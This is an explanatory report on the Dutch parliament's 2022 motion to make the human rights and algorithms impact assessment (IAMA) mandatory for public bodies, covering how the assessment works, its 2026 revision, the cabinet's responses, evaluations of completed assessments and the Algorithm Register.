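# The Dutch parliamentary push to make the human rights assessment for government algorithms (IAMA) mandatory

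## What is the IAMA, and why did parliament take it up?

In April 2022 the Dutch House of Representatives adopted a motion asking the government to require a human rights assessment before public bodies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. The assessment is the Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA), which some English texts call FRAIA. More than four years later, no national law imposes this requirement. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (the Interior Ministry) recommends the IAMA, and European law will impose only a narrower obligation.

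The background is the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch Tax Administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare benefit. A risk-scoring model ranked applications, and officials examined those with high scores. The model counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Using an algorithm to choose which people or files an official will check is called risk selection. The official still makes the decision, but the algorithm has already influenced who comes under suspicion.

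The Interior Ministry commissioned Utrecht University to develop a tool that would make public bodies think about such effects beforehand. Janneke Gerards, a professor of fundamental rights, wrote it with Mirko Tobias Schäfer, Arthur Vankan and Iris Muis of the university's Data School, and the first version appeared in 2021. The university said the work was meant to prevent another benefits affair, in a news item also published as PONT Data&Privacy's *Lower House approves mandatory use of Human Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment* (2022). Businesses can also use the tool, according to Utrecht Data School's *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA)*, but its questions are written with government in mind.

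### How an assessment runs

An IAMA is a structured group discussion that leaves a written record. A public body can hold one when it considers developing, buying, adjusting or using an algorithm, or to reflect on one already in use. "Algorithm" here means any set of rules that a computer follows automatically to solve a problem or answer a question, including both simple decision rules and neural networks.

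The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), the English edition of version 1, gives the client who commissions the algorithm the main responsibility for the assessment. A project leader, a legal adviser and a domain expert (an employee who knows the field in which the algorithm will be used) take part throughout. Data scientists, security officers and communications staff join for the parts that concern them. The document also lists citizen panels and interest groups, mostly with the qualifier "possibly".

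The guidance for the current version is more practical. In *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026) want the group to include at least two people who understand the technology, so that it does not depend on one person's account. They also want a chair with no stake in the case. Somebody types each answer into the form on a shared screen, and the group approves it before moving on. If nobody can answer a question, it becomes an action point with a named owner.

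*Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a group of four to seven people complete the form, and suggests two two-hour sessions followed by a final one-hour session. Between sessions, a lawyer looks up the relevant legislation and case law.

The team advises on whether to use the algorithm and under what conditions, and a responsible official or politician then decides. The completed form, which no outside body has to approve, records the answers and the main considerations behind them. In an interview published by the Government of the Netherlands (2024), Julia Straatman of Utrecht University described this interactive PDF as the organisation's accountability documentation.

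### The four parts of version 1

Version 1 of the IAMA has 57 questions. The first part has 8, the second 23, the third 19 and the fourth 7, according to Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), consultants who evaluated completed assessments for the Interior Ministry.

Part 1 (8 questions) is about why the organisation wants an algorithm. The team defines the problem, the objective, the public values at stake, the legal basis and the division of responsibilities. The objective has to be concrete enough to measure the algorithm against later. "Protection of national security" is too vague, but mapping indicators of terrorism risk at specific locations would be acceptable. The organisation cannot use the algorithm if it is likely to affect people's lives or freedom and has no adequate legal basis, or if the organisation cannot ensure that responsibilities are clear.

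Part 2 (23 questions) covers the data and the algorithm: where the data come from, which biases they contain, how secure they are, how often the algorithm is wrong and whether anyone can explain its results. To show the danger of unsuitable training data, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations describes a model that had to tell huskies from wolves but learned to look at the background, because the wolves in the pictures tended to stand in snow. For algorithms whose rules people write, the team examines the expertise behind the rules. For self-learning algorithms, which find patterns in data, it examines the training data and whether they resemble the setting in which the algorithm will operate.

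Part 3 (19 questions) covers implementation and use. Its premise is that an algorithm's undesired effects always come from the way people apply it. So the team describes which decisions are based on the output, what employees may do with it, what citizens will notice, how the organisation will inform them, and who will keep checking the system once it runs.

Part 4 (7 questions) is the human rights assessment itself, set out as a seven-step roadmap.

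### The human rights steps in an invented case

In this invented example, a municipality pays social assistance to 4,000 households and has the staff to check 400 files a year. It wants a self-learning tool, trained on the results of earlier checks, to pick the 400. The characteristics the tool uses include frequent changes of address, late paperwork and requests for an interpreter.

The team begins by listing the fundamental rights the tool may affect. Every team must consider at least equal treatment, protection of personal data, and procedural rights such as the right to a reasoned decision. The benefit tool affects all three.

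Next the team looks for specific legislation. For personal data, the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, already contains the full test, so the team uses that instead of the rest of the roadmap. Equal treatment law is less conclusive. Unlike race or nationality, asking for an interpreter is not a protected ground, but most people who ask for one are of foreign origin. Selecting on it may therefore be indirect discrimination, which the law forbids unless it is justified. The rest of the roadmap is roughly the test for that justification.

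The third step is to grade the seriousness of the interference as red, yellow or green, depending on how close it comes to the core of the right. The invented team chooses red for equal treatment, because the tool would send inspectors disproportionately to one group. It chooses green for procedural rights, because everyone can still object and receives an explanation. The ministry concedes that there is no objectively right grade, but the team must explain its choice because the colour determines how much proof the later steps require.

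The team then copies its objectives from Part 1 (fewer wrong payments, better use of staff time) and asks whether the tool is suitable for reaching them. This is a factual question of whether it finds more wrong payments than case officers do now. Under code red, a supplier's assurance is not enough, and the municipality would have to test the tool on its own past files. That is difficult because the files reflect whom case officers chose to check. If they used to check people with interpreters more often, the files will show more errors in that group just because officers looked for them more often. The tool would learn to flag that group more often, and it would score well for doing so in a test on the same files.

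After suitability, the team assesses necessity, which means asking whether a less intrusive option would work. The municipality could draw files at random, send reminders before reporting deadlines, or run the tool without the interpreter characteristic. A team that chooses an adapted version has to take it through the roadmap again. The adapted tool might find slightly fewer wrong payments, and the ministry offers no fixed rule for weighing that loss against the lighter interference. It does say that a team with a red or yellow code has very good reason to consider dropping the algorithm if no measure removes its doubts about necessity.

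The last step is to weigh the objectives against the rights. The invented team rejects the original tool but accepts the version without the interpreter characteristic, provided that some of the 400 files are drawn at random so that the municipality can see whether address changes now single out the same people. Another team could reasonably have refused both versions. In the ministry's own fictional example, a predictive algorithm against social security fraud is rejected because the stigma for a protected group outweighs the benefits, even with mitigating measures.

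Two careful teams can complete the same IAMA form and reach opposite conclusions. The mandatory IAMA that the House requested would require a public body to deliberate and keep a record, but the body would still reach its own conclusion.

### What version 2 changed

The second version appeared in February 2026. Utrecht University developed it with the research firm Dialogic, according to Dialogic's *Impact Assessment Human Rights and Algorithms (IAMA)* (2026). They did so partly because of user feedback that Straatman, Muis and colleagues had gathered from 15 assessments in *FRAIA in action* (2024). They were also responding to the EU AI Act, whose Article 27 will require certain users of high-risk AI systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). An icon now marks the questions that correspond to that article. Organisations do not have to redo assessments they completed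 with version 1.

Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026), the official announcement, presents the new version as simpler. Its layout is simpler, but it has 68 numbered questions, up from 57. The English edition of version 1 ran to 99 pages with explanations between the questions, while the new form has 52 pages and a separate document for the explanations. Rule-based and self-learning algorithms have separate questions about how they came about, so most teams can skip one set and answer about as many questions as before.

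The changes to the human rights part save more work. The team now looks first for specific legislation and case law, and if these settle whether the interference is justified, it goes straight to the conclusion. Only if the law does not settle the question does the team grade seriousness (serious, medium or light, without the colours) and examine suitability and necessity. This spares teams much abstract discussion but makes the outcome depend more on one lawyer's research.

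The balancing of interests has moved to a new Part 5, where the team sets out which interests the algorithm serves and which it harms, and writes its advice. The team also lists the risks that will remain after all measures, which the responsible official or politician must knowingly accept or reject. Version 1 had no such step. Other additions concern daily use: whether an employee can depart from the algorithm's outcome, whether staff and citizens can easily report problems, and whether the people affected can opt out.

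Version 2 has a looser legal basis requirement. In version 1, the team had to find a legal basis that clearly allowed the use of an algorithm. Under the new guidance, the law only has to clearly describe the task or process in which the algorithm plays a part. This makes a considerable difference for the invented municipality, because a statutory task of checking benefit claims is far easier to point to than a provision that permits algorithmic selection.

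Version 2 of the IAMA is meant for high-risk AI systems and for impactful algorithms, which fall outside the high-risk category but have direct legal effects or influence how the government categorises people. Gerards and colleagues admit that generative AI does not fit the IAMA easily, because a public body usually buys such a model ready-made, cannot find out what data went into it, and could use it for almost anything. They advise assessing concrete uses with a defined purpose and concentrating on bias in the output.

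### How an IAMA differs from a DPIA

Dutch public bodies already carry out data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), which the GDPR requires for risky processing of personal data. The IAMA overlaps with the DPIA, and a team can copy answers from one to the other, for instance on objectives. But the IAMA lacks comparable legal force. When a DPIA is required, the organisation must complete it before processing the data, and must consult the data protection authority if large risks remain that it cannot sufficiently limit.

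A DPIA is also narrower. It covers the handling of personal data, whereas an IAMA covers the whole process around the algorithm, including harm unrelated to data handling. In the invented case, a DPIA would examine whether the municipality may use address histories for this purpose and how well it protects them. An IAMA would examine whether the tool works better than a random draw and whether employees will dare to overrule it. For this reason, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations holds that a DPIA cannot replace an IAMA.

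### What a motion can and cannot do

A motion is a statement by the House, usually addressed to the government, and does not change any legal text. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *The right to propose motions*, the standard wording is that the House "requests the Government" to do something. Members also have stronger instruments, including the right to propose bills and the right to amend government bills, according to the House's *MPs' rights*. A bill becomes binding law once both chambers of parliament have passed it and it has received royal assent. An amendment changes the text of a bill and becomes law along with it.

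Governments usually do what an adopted motion asks. A minister can legally decline the request or carry it out in a weaker form, but will then have to answer for it in the House, which can in the extreme case withdraw its confidence in the minister.

Early reports overstated what the 2022 motion did. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation, wrote in *Netherlands sets precedent for human rights safeguards in use of AI* (2022) that parliament had agreed to make the assessments mandatory. The title of an article on PONT Data&Privacy gives the same impression, but the text below it accurately describes the motion as one that only "paves the way". The motion was a request to the cabinet, so a municipality that introduced a fraud model in May 2022 without an IAMA would not have breached any duty created by the motion.

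## What did the House ask for, and what did the cabinet do?

In *Motie van de leden Bouchallikh en Dekker-Abdulaziz*, Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz (2022) asked the government to make "this impact assessment" compulsory before algorithms are used to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and to require publication of the assessments where possible. Their only argument was that a compulsory assessment can help prevent misuse of algorithms.

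"This impact assessment" refers to the IAMA, so another tool would not satisfy the motion. The motion's scope is broad. The word "evaluations" brings in risk selection, and the motion sets no minimum level of risk and makes no exception for simple rules. Taken literally, it would require an IAMA for a three-line formula that calculates a parent's contribution to school transport, just as for a self-learning fraud model, though the two members may not have wanted that.

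Bouchallikh presented the motion in a debate on digital government, and both the cabinet and ECNL took it to be about public bodies, although the text does not mention them.

The motion sets no deadline, provides no penalty for skipping an assessment and names no body to check whether one took place. It asks for publication "where possible" but doesn't specify who may decide that publication is impossible. The phrase "before the use" is also hard to apply to a system that has been running for years. Such a system might need an IAMA before its use continues, or it might be exempt.

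### The debate and the vote

Another motion from the same debate did cover existing systems. Leijten of the Socialist Party and four other members, including Bouchallikh, asked the government to stop risk profiling without a specific suspicion until it had cleaned up its contaminated data and carried out the human rights test. Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary (junior minister) for digitalisation, advised against this, according to the House's record, *Digitale overheid, datagebruik en algoritmen, digitale identiteit* (Tweede Kamer, 2022). She thought it was too big a step and would cut deeply into the government's work. Leijten then asked for a guarantee that unlawful risk models were no longer in use. Van Huffelen said she could not give a 100 per cent guarantee while ministries were still checking.

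Her reply to the 2022 motion was much shorter. She gave the motion "oordeel Kamer", which leaves the judgement to the House and signals that the cabinet does not object. She attached no conditions and did not raise scope, cost or legislation.

On 5 April 2022, the House voted on a motion to make the human rights assessment compulsory before an algorithm is used, and on Leijten's motion to halt risk profiling that was already going on. *Stemmingen moties Digitale overheid, datagebruik en algoritmen, digitale identiteit* (Tweede Kamer, 2022) lists only the SGP, JA21, the PVV and FVD, all parties on the right, as opponents of the first motion. Leijten's motion failed. The four governing coalition parties, D66, the VVD, the CDA and the ChristenUnie, were the only ones that voted for the first motion and against Leijten's.

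### The first replies

The cabinet replied in letters from the Interior Ministry (Ministerie van BZK). Most have the same title, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, so readers can distinguish them only by date.

In the ministry's letter of 24 May 2022, Van Huffelen suggested using the IAMA for national government systems that might carry a high risk of human rights violations. Her suggestion was far narrower than the 2022 motion, but she was responding to a different motion, by Koekkoek of the party Volt, which covered only national government and its agencies. The letter is therefore weak evidence that she had already decided to narrow the House's request.

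The letter of 4 July 2022 responds to *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 report in which Amnesty International examined the role of algorithms in the childcare benefits scandal. Amnesty recommended a "compulsory and binding" human rights test, which would also apply to law enforcement. Public bodies would carry it out during design, development, use and evaluation, and would involve independent experts and people from the groups at risk. The recommendation went beyond the 2022 motion, which did not ask for a binding result.

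Van Huffelen agreed that public bodies must test algorithmic decision systems for their effect on human rights. She pointed out that several tests already existed or were on their way, including the DPIA and the risk analysis in the draft EU AI Act. Some were unfinished or too little used, and public bodies needed to know which to use when. The House had asked her to make the IAMA compulsory, but she said only that she had promised to examine whether it could be.

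In the same letter, Van Huffelen noted that the coalition agreement already promised a law under which algorithms would be checked for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness.

### The letter of 7 October 2022

The cabinet responded most fully to the 2022 motion in the letter of 7 October 2022, which deals with about a dozen motions. Van Huffelen wrote that the cabinet agreed that a duty to carry out a human rights impact assessment "such as the IAMA" was desirable. It was examining how to introduce this duty in addition to existing ones such as the DPIA. It also wanted to consider the duty together with the AI Act, because the compulsory risk analysis in the draft act resembled the IAMA. She restated the House's request for publication but did not address it in her response to the motion.

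In the letter, Van Huffelen agreed that a duty to carry out the IAMA was desirable, but she did not promise to introduce one. Elsewhere in the letter, she said the cabinet would oblige public bodies to set up an algorithm register, so the softer wording on the IAMA was probably deliberate.

In the meantime, she announced a working arrangement with the ministries. A ministry with an ICT project involving a high-risk algorithm, as defined in the draft AI Act, would carry out an IAMA "or a similar instrument" and determine the risks of human rights violations. If it found any, the chief information officer (CIO) of national government would ask the ministry's own CIO to give an opinion together with other officials concerned, based on a framework that did not yet exist.

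| | The 2022 motion | The arrangement of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Not specified, but understood as public bodies in general | Ministries |
| Which algorithms | All that evaluate people or decide about them | High-risk algorithms in ICT projects |
| Which assessment | The IAMA | The IAMA or a similar instrument |
| Force | Compulsory | An agreement with the ministries |
| Who checks | Not specified | The ministry's own CIO, if there are human rights risks |

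The arrangement adds something only in the last row, and there the ministry that wants the algorithm also does the check. Allowing a similar instrument in place of the IAMA seems the least harmful of the restrictions. The Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management, for example, has developed its own AI Impact Assessment, and making it switch to the IAMA might achieve little. But Van Huffelen did not define "similar", so a much less thorough questionnaire could qualify.

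Restricting the arrangement to ministries matters much more. It would have required nothing of the invented municipality that wanted to select 400 social assistance files for checks. Van Huffelen did say that she was talking to municipalities, provinces and water boards about including the same way of working in administrative agreements. For public bodies in general, the coming framework would only be advisory.

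### A second motion and a promise to the Senate

On 21 March 2023, Van Huffelen made a promise in the Senate to Veldhoen, a GroenLinks member. According to *Moties en toezeggingen afgedaan met verzamelbrief*, a list of such promises, human rights tests of AI use would be carried out, repeated and made public. The 2022 motion had not asked for repeat tests. The Senate's own entry for the promise, *Publicatie mensenrechtentoetsen AI-gebruik* (Eerste Kamer, 2023), lists it as "partly fulfilled".

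Dekker-Abdulaziz returned to the subject in the House on 13 June 2023. In her motion, *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2023), she observed that the IAMA and the Algorithm Register were still little used. She asked the government to make both compulsory "from now on" for all new high-risk algorithms in national government. The motion mentions existing algorithms only in a further request that each ministry report yearly on its progress with registration. It does not ask ministries to publish their assessments or to report how many they have done.

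The House adopted it a week later. JA21, the PVV, FVD and the Van Haga group voted against, according to *Stemming motie Jaarverslagen en slotwetten BZK, EZK en JenV 2022 inzake digitalisering* (Tweede Kamer, 2023). The SGP, which had opposed the 2022 motion, voted in favour.

With this vote, the House came close to the scope the cabinet had already chosen, which makes it harder to argue that the cabinet alone narrowed the plan. The 2023 motion still called for an obligation to use the IAMA itself, and it did not withdraw the earlier motion.

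### The IAMA becomes a recommendation

In the letter of 7 July 2023, Van Huffelen wrote that she would carry out the 2023 motion. She enclosed the first version of the Algorithm Framework, then called the implementation framework. It lists a human rights test such as the IAMA as an "advised measure".

The Algorithm Framework brings together rules and advice on algorithms that were scattered over many documents. It is meant for all of government, including municipalities, and its first version had seven themes, such as human control, privacy and non-discrimination. Some of its contents are legal obligations, such as those in the GDPR, while others are guidelines and good practices. The IAMA is in the second group, so a public body can skip it without breaking a rule. Van Huffelen stressed that the framework was not a checklist and that its users would have to keep thinking for themselves.

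On the broader demand in the 2022 motion, she repeated that she wanted to consider it together with the AI Act.

A year later, the commitment to carry out the 2023 motion looked much like the 2022 arrangement. In the letter of 6 June 2024, Van Huffelen told the Senate about an agreement to carry out a human rights test for all new high-risk AI systems in national government. She called the IAMA one example of such a test. She encouraged public bodies to publish their assessments using a special field in the Algorithm Register. In exceptional cases, such as criminal investigation, defence and intelligence work, a body might publish only part of an assessment or none of it.

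In October 2024 the cabinet went a little further and said it wanted to make a human rights test more binding for specific types of algorithm. By the end of 2025 it had become more cautious again. Van Marum, by then state secretary, wrote in the letter of 18 December 2025 that the ministry was exploring the options and had to consult ministries, agencies and local governments. Van Marum did not name the types of algorithm. The Senate would hear before the end of 2026 whether the assessment would become more binding. The letter also gave 3 August 2026 as the starting date of the European duty, which has since moved.

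Two letters from the summer of 2026 touch on the subject but do not settle it. On 12 June, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (Ministerie van BZK, 2026) announced research into whether a statutory basis for automated risk selection would better protect people's rights. Such a law could include a compulsory assessment, but the ministry did not propose one.

On 10 July, state secretaries Aerdts and Van der Burg (2026) sent the House an evaluation of completed IAMAs. They wrote in *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* that the depth of the assessments varied greatly and that the findings were valuable in light of the coming European duty for high-risk AI systems. The passage on the IAMA does not mention a national duty.

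Van Marum had promised to settle the question, but no answer had come to light by 5 December 2026, a little under four weeks before the promised period ended.

### Should there be a national duty?

The Interior Ministry has made some of the best arguments for making the IAMA mandatory. In July 2023, Van Huffelen named three important causes of problems with government algorithms: nobody sets clear criteria in advance, checks come too late, and existing controls fall short because it is not always clear whether or how an algorithm is being used. An assessment before use addresses at least the first two.

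Recommendations have also worked slowly. Dekker-Abdulaziz found little use of the IAMA two years after its publication. The Algorithm Register, which is also voluntary, grew only from 109 to 123 entries in the first half of 2023, and Van Huffelen wrote that this had to improve. A recommendation is also most likely to persuade organisations that already worry about human rights, while a duty would reach the others. Amnesty kept up its demand, and *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* ("Algorithm policy cannot prevent a new benefits scandal"; Amnesty International, 2023) discusses a compulsory and binding test before any other measure.

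A mandatory IAMA might also achieve little without any check on quality, an argument the cabinet has hardly used. If assessments vary greatly in depth even among organisations that mostly chose to do one, a duty could add many hurriedly completed forms.

The cabinet's own reasons for holding back are different.

Van Huffelen said in 2022 that a compulsory IAMA had to fit with the DPIA and the AI Act. The IAMA does overlap with the DPIA, which she noted includes a test for discrimination. But the ministry already had guidance on doing the two together in January 2023. It is now developing an online form that would combine them where possible with the European assessment, according to *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (Ministerie van BZK), an annex to the letter of 12 June 2026. If one form can serve several assessments, duplication can be addressed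 through the form's design and is no reason to reject a compulsory IAMA.

The overlap with the AI Act applies only to high-risk AI systems. Aerdts and Van der Burg wrote that most risk selection algorithms in national government can count as impactful algorithms, which fall outside that category. A national duty to assess these algorithms would not duplicate the European assessment, and it would cover the kind of algorithm use that first drew parliament's attention.

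In July 2023, Van Huffelen gave a related reason for not yet proposing a law on the Algorithm Register. She said that a bill drafted before the AI Act was final would save no time, might not fit the European rules, and would subject public bodies to one set of obligations after another. That reasoning was sensible then and would have applied to the IAMA too, but it largely no longer applies because the EU member states adopted the final text in May 2024. Van Huffelen also wanted extra registration rules for some simpler systems outside the act, because these too had led to discrimination.

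The cabinet has not published a figure for what a compulsory IAMA would cost. The recommended sessions for the current version total 20 to 35 working hours for the whole group, excluding preparation and legal research. This is modest for a tool that will score thousands of citizens, but it would be excessive for every small formula that the 2022 motion literally covers.

Finding the answers is the more expensive part. The letter of 12 June 2026 reports that public bodies across government want concrete guidance on testing for bias, and that it is unclear when they may use sensitive personal data for such tests. An organisation cannot show that its tool treats groups equally if it does not know how to measure this or whether it is allowed to. The same letter calls for a phased approach because public service organisations need time, and leaves any structural funding to be decided in the budget.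 These difficulties are a good argument for introducing a duty in stages, perhaps starting with risk selection, but a weaker one for having no duty, since the ministry already offered expertise and money to bodies that could not carry out an IAMA themselves.

Van Marum's letter of December 2025 started from the principle that public bodies are themselves responsible for using algorithms properly and assessing the effect on fundamental rights. That is true, but it is not an argument against making the IAMA mandatory. Organisations are also responsible for the personal data they process, and the GDPR still requires them to do a DPIA when the risks are high.

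The principle does help explain why the ministry has relied on agreements and advice. A state secretary can make arrangements with other ministries, but a general obligation for municipalities needs a basis in law. Van Huffelen wrote in July 2022 that a compulsory register required legislation. The same presumably holds for the IAMA, and the cabinet has not sent parliament a bill to make it compulsory.

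## Are the assessments done well, and can the public see them?

Two studies have examined how public bodies carry out the IAMA. *FRAIA in action* (in Dutch, *IAMA in actie*; Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) covered 15 assessments. Participants began sceptical and ended pleasantly surprised, according to the summary by Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026). They thought the IAMA started a conversation and helped them learn from colleagues in other fields. But they struggled to find a time everyone could attend, wanted fewer questions, interpreted some questions differently and often did not know when an answer was good enough.

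The positive reactions came from sceptics, which makes them more credible, but they are still weak evidence of quality. The study was also meant to encourage use of the IAMA, Muis had helped to write the tool, and participants can enjoy a discussion that produces a poor assessment.

### Ten assessments, graded answer by answer

Blijden and colleagues, of the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, studied the written answers in completed IAMAs. The Interior Ministry invited dozens of public bodies to take part, and five responded, supplying ten IAMAs on algorithms ranging from simple decision trees to generative AI. All ten followed version 1, which gave the researchers 570 answers to grade.

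An answer was "complete" if it covered every element of the question and gave reasons a reader could follow, and "sufficient" if it named the main elements but hardly supported them. "Incomplete" answers were missing, irrelevant or too vague. Most answers under "other" were unreadable because some organisations had saved the form as a flat PDF, in which the text boxes no longer scrolled.

| Part of the IAMA | Complete | Sufficient | Incomplete | Other |
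|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reasons for the algorithm | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| 2. Data and algorithm | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| 3. Implementation and use | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| 4. Human rights | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

Across the ten IAMAs, about three in ten answers were incomplete. Four of the assessments were of high quality, with full and reasoned answers to most questions, but the other six had many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. The researchers graded fairly leniently, giving credit for points that an organisation had skipped in the IAMA but dealt with in a privacy assessment.

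Some of the gaps are basic. Three IAMAs did not make clear what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve, and six did not explain who would be responsible once the algorithm was finished. Four were incomplete on the legal basis, although Blijden and colleagues add that version 1 did not make clear when such a basis was necessary or adequate.

The questions about bias caused confusion. Some teams wrote about the quality of their data, others listed the indicators they used, and others discussed discrimination. Many answers in Part 2 described a procedure instead of a result. For example, a team would answer a question about how good the data were by writing who checks them. In the invented municipality that wants a tool to pick 400 social assistance files, the team could name the data team without saying whether case officers used to check people who had interpreters more often.

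### The human rights part

All five organisations found Part 4, the human rights assessment, the hardest, and the ten IAMAs differed most in that part. In the good ones, the team named the rights at stake and the relevant legal provisions, and reasoned from the position of the people affected. It also backed its claims of effectiveness with empirical arguments and considered alternatives, including some without technology.

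In the weak assessments, teams often gave no reasons, discussed only some of the rights or were inconsistent from one question to the next. Some argued only that the algorithm improved on the old way of working, without showing that it could achieve its objective. The necessity test was most often incomplete, because teams did not look into alternatives or ways to limit the harm. This omission is serious because a team that skips the necessity test has little reason to change the tool. In the invented case, the municipality considered dropping the interpreter characteristic during this test.

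Lack of expertise explains much of this. Most of the organisations had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford advice from an outside specialist. Four of the five had appointed someone to guide the process, but that guidance was mainly about running the sessions. Group discussion worked reasonably well for the earlier parts but helped less with this one. Participants tended to argue from their own position or interests, and sometimes turned quickly to how the algorithm would benefit people's rights.

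The organisations also supplied six privacy assessments, all reasonable to excellent. The same organisation could produce a thorough privacy assessment and a hasty IAMA. Organisations can get privacy guidance from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch Data Protection Authority, and from its European counterpart. They have little comparable guidance on human rights, and no law requires them to do an IAMA. The difference in quality gives some support for making the IAMA mandatory, but six documents are not enough to establish whether the law, the guidance or longer experience explains it.

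### How much the evaluation proves

The five organisations volunteered, so they may care more about the subject than others, or be more confident in their work. If so, the average IAMA could be worse than these ten. Blijden and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small sample. They also judged only whether the answers fitted the questions and were consistent, not whether they were true, so a well-argued IAMA that wrongly described a harmful algorithm as harmless could have received top grades.

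A poorly completed form can also follow a good discussion. All the organisations said the IAMA had helped start ethical conversations that they had previously held much less or not at all. Some of the insights from these conversations were never written on the form. The organisation still benefits from them, but a citizen or auditor who wants to check the decision has only the form.

The researchers asked in interviews whether an organisation had ever concluded from an IAMA that it could not use an algorithm. Their report does not give the answers, which would reveal more about the effect of the IAMA than the grades do.

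Organisations compared assessing an algorithm already in use to "overdue maintenance", because the participants had not helped develop it and could change little. Even for newer algorithms, the IAMA sometimes came too late for a meaningful discussion of why the organisation wanted an algorithm. The assessments took between one week and a year and a half.

Blijden and colleagues advise the ministry to develop guidelines and sample answers, possibly with the AP and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. They also want a safe setting for sharing assessments, which organisations are now very reluctant to do. They recommend a short "pre-IAMA" to establish whether a full assessment is necessary. Simple decision rules laid down in law might not need a full assessment if the legislator has already weighed their effect on fundamental rights. The 2024 study had recommended a similar test. Such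 a test would answer much of the objection that the 2022 motion literally covers every small formula.

The researchers also recommend a shorter IAMA that concentrates on human rights. Version 2 came out after they had finished their draft, so the evaluation cannot show whether the new version leads to better assessments. The ministry has some time left to act on the other recommendations, because the European duty to assess high-risk AI systems does not apply until December 2027, according to Monterie (2026) in *AP waarschuwt*.

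### What the Algorithm Register contains

Asked in the IAMA how they would communicate about the algorithm, several teams wrote only that they would publish it in the Algorithm Register, a public website where public bodies describe their own algorithms. The register originated in motions by Klaver of GroenLinks, who asked the government to set it up, and Dassen of Volt, who asked the government to make it compulsory.

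According to the letter of 7 October 2022 (Ministerie van BZK, 2022), an entry should cover, among other things, the algorithm's purpose, its expected consequences and whether its use is proportionate. The current form also has fields for how the algorithm works technically, the considerations for and against, and any impact assessments.

Category A is for high-risk AI systems and category B for impactful algorithms. Organisations can publish other algorithms in category C for transparency. The Authority for Consumers and Markets had nothing in A or B in 2025, but planned to publish 10 to 20 of its roughly 50 other algorithms.

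Official letters disagree about when the register opened. In a letter of 9 September 2025, Van Marum put the launch in early 2022 (Ministerie van BZK, 2025). This is almost certainly wrong, because in October 2022 Van Huffelen was still describing a register that the cabinet was setting up. She had asked organisations to publish recently screened algorithms in it by the end of that year, if possible. A later Tweede Kamer committee record lists a letter of 21 December 2022 on the state of the register, and the register had 109 entries by early 2023, so it most likely launched in December 2022. Van Marum may have been thinking of the earlier pilots.

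The register grew slowly at first. It had 675 entries on 1 January 2025 and, according to Van Marum, 1,000 by September. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) puts the September figure at 1,110 and the April 2026 figure at 1,421. The biggest monthly increase was 81 entries in December 2025, just before a deadline for high-risk AI systems. The register gained about 29 entries a month in the first four months of 2026. By June 2026, 513 organisations had joined, an average of roughly three entries each.

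It is hard to say how complete the register is, because nobody has a reliable count of the algorithms that belong in it. Open State's *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024) estimated that about 2 per cent of impactful algorithms had been published after two years, and found that ministries had supplied only 4 per cent of all entries. The first figure depends on an estimate of how many such algorithms exist, but even if that estimate was several times too high, most of them were missing.

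### From a promised duty to "not yet"

In October 2022 the cabinet promised a compulsory register that would include at least the high-risk algorithms, but in July 2023 Van Huffelen postponed the law until the AI Act was final. In January 2025, with the act in place, members of the House asked the government to explore whether this was now the right time for a statutory duty.

The House also tried to speed up voluntary registration. Ministries had already agreed to register at least all their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. Six Dijkstra (NSC) observed in a motion that the register still contained very little, and the House asked each ministry for a plan to register its impactful algorithms as well. The deadline for registering these is the end of 2026.

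The ministries' replies show how much work remained. The Ministerie van Algemene Zaken (2025), the prime minister's own ministry, had one algorithm in the register. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken (2025), responsible for economic affairs, counted 19 entries. Five of the ten organisations it listed had none in the register, some because they had found no algorithms that belonged in it. The National Coordinator Groningen had published one of its four impactful algorithms. For the enterprise agency RVO, the letter gives 10 entries in one place and 13 in another. The minister also pointed out that registration takes scarce ICT staff whom agencies need for other work, such as modernising their systems.

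In the letter of 9 September 2025, Van Marum considered a statutory duty "not yet" opportune, mainly because organisations were making progress without one. The number of entries was rising and ministries had made commitments. He also wanted to turn the Algorithm Framework into a standard that independent IT auditors could use to check organisations. An organisation's board would then have to account for the auditor's opinion to elected representatives, such as the municipal council, and supervisors could build on this.

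A duty to register does not guarantee good entries, so audits would be a useful addition. They cannot replace the duty, because an auditor can check an entry only if the organisation has made one. The plan also assumed that organisations would know the Algorithm Framework and be able to apply it. Van Marum asked the government's audit service, the Auditdienst Rijk, to study the framework and the quality of the register.

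### What the audit service found

Both studies appeared on 23 October 2026 and covered only national government organisations. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarises them for municipalities, which use the same framework and register.

The study of the Algorithm Framework covered eight organisations, including the Tax Administration and the benefits agency UWV. Six barely knew the framework beforehand. Employees who develop and manage algorithms found it too complex. Only three organisations could largely demonstrate that their algorithm complied with the GDPR, and only two algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. The last two results are more worrying than the unfamiliarity. An organisation can do good work without having read the framework, but GDPR compliance is a legal obligation, and it is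 hard to know whether an algorithm works without indicators.

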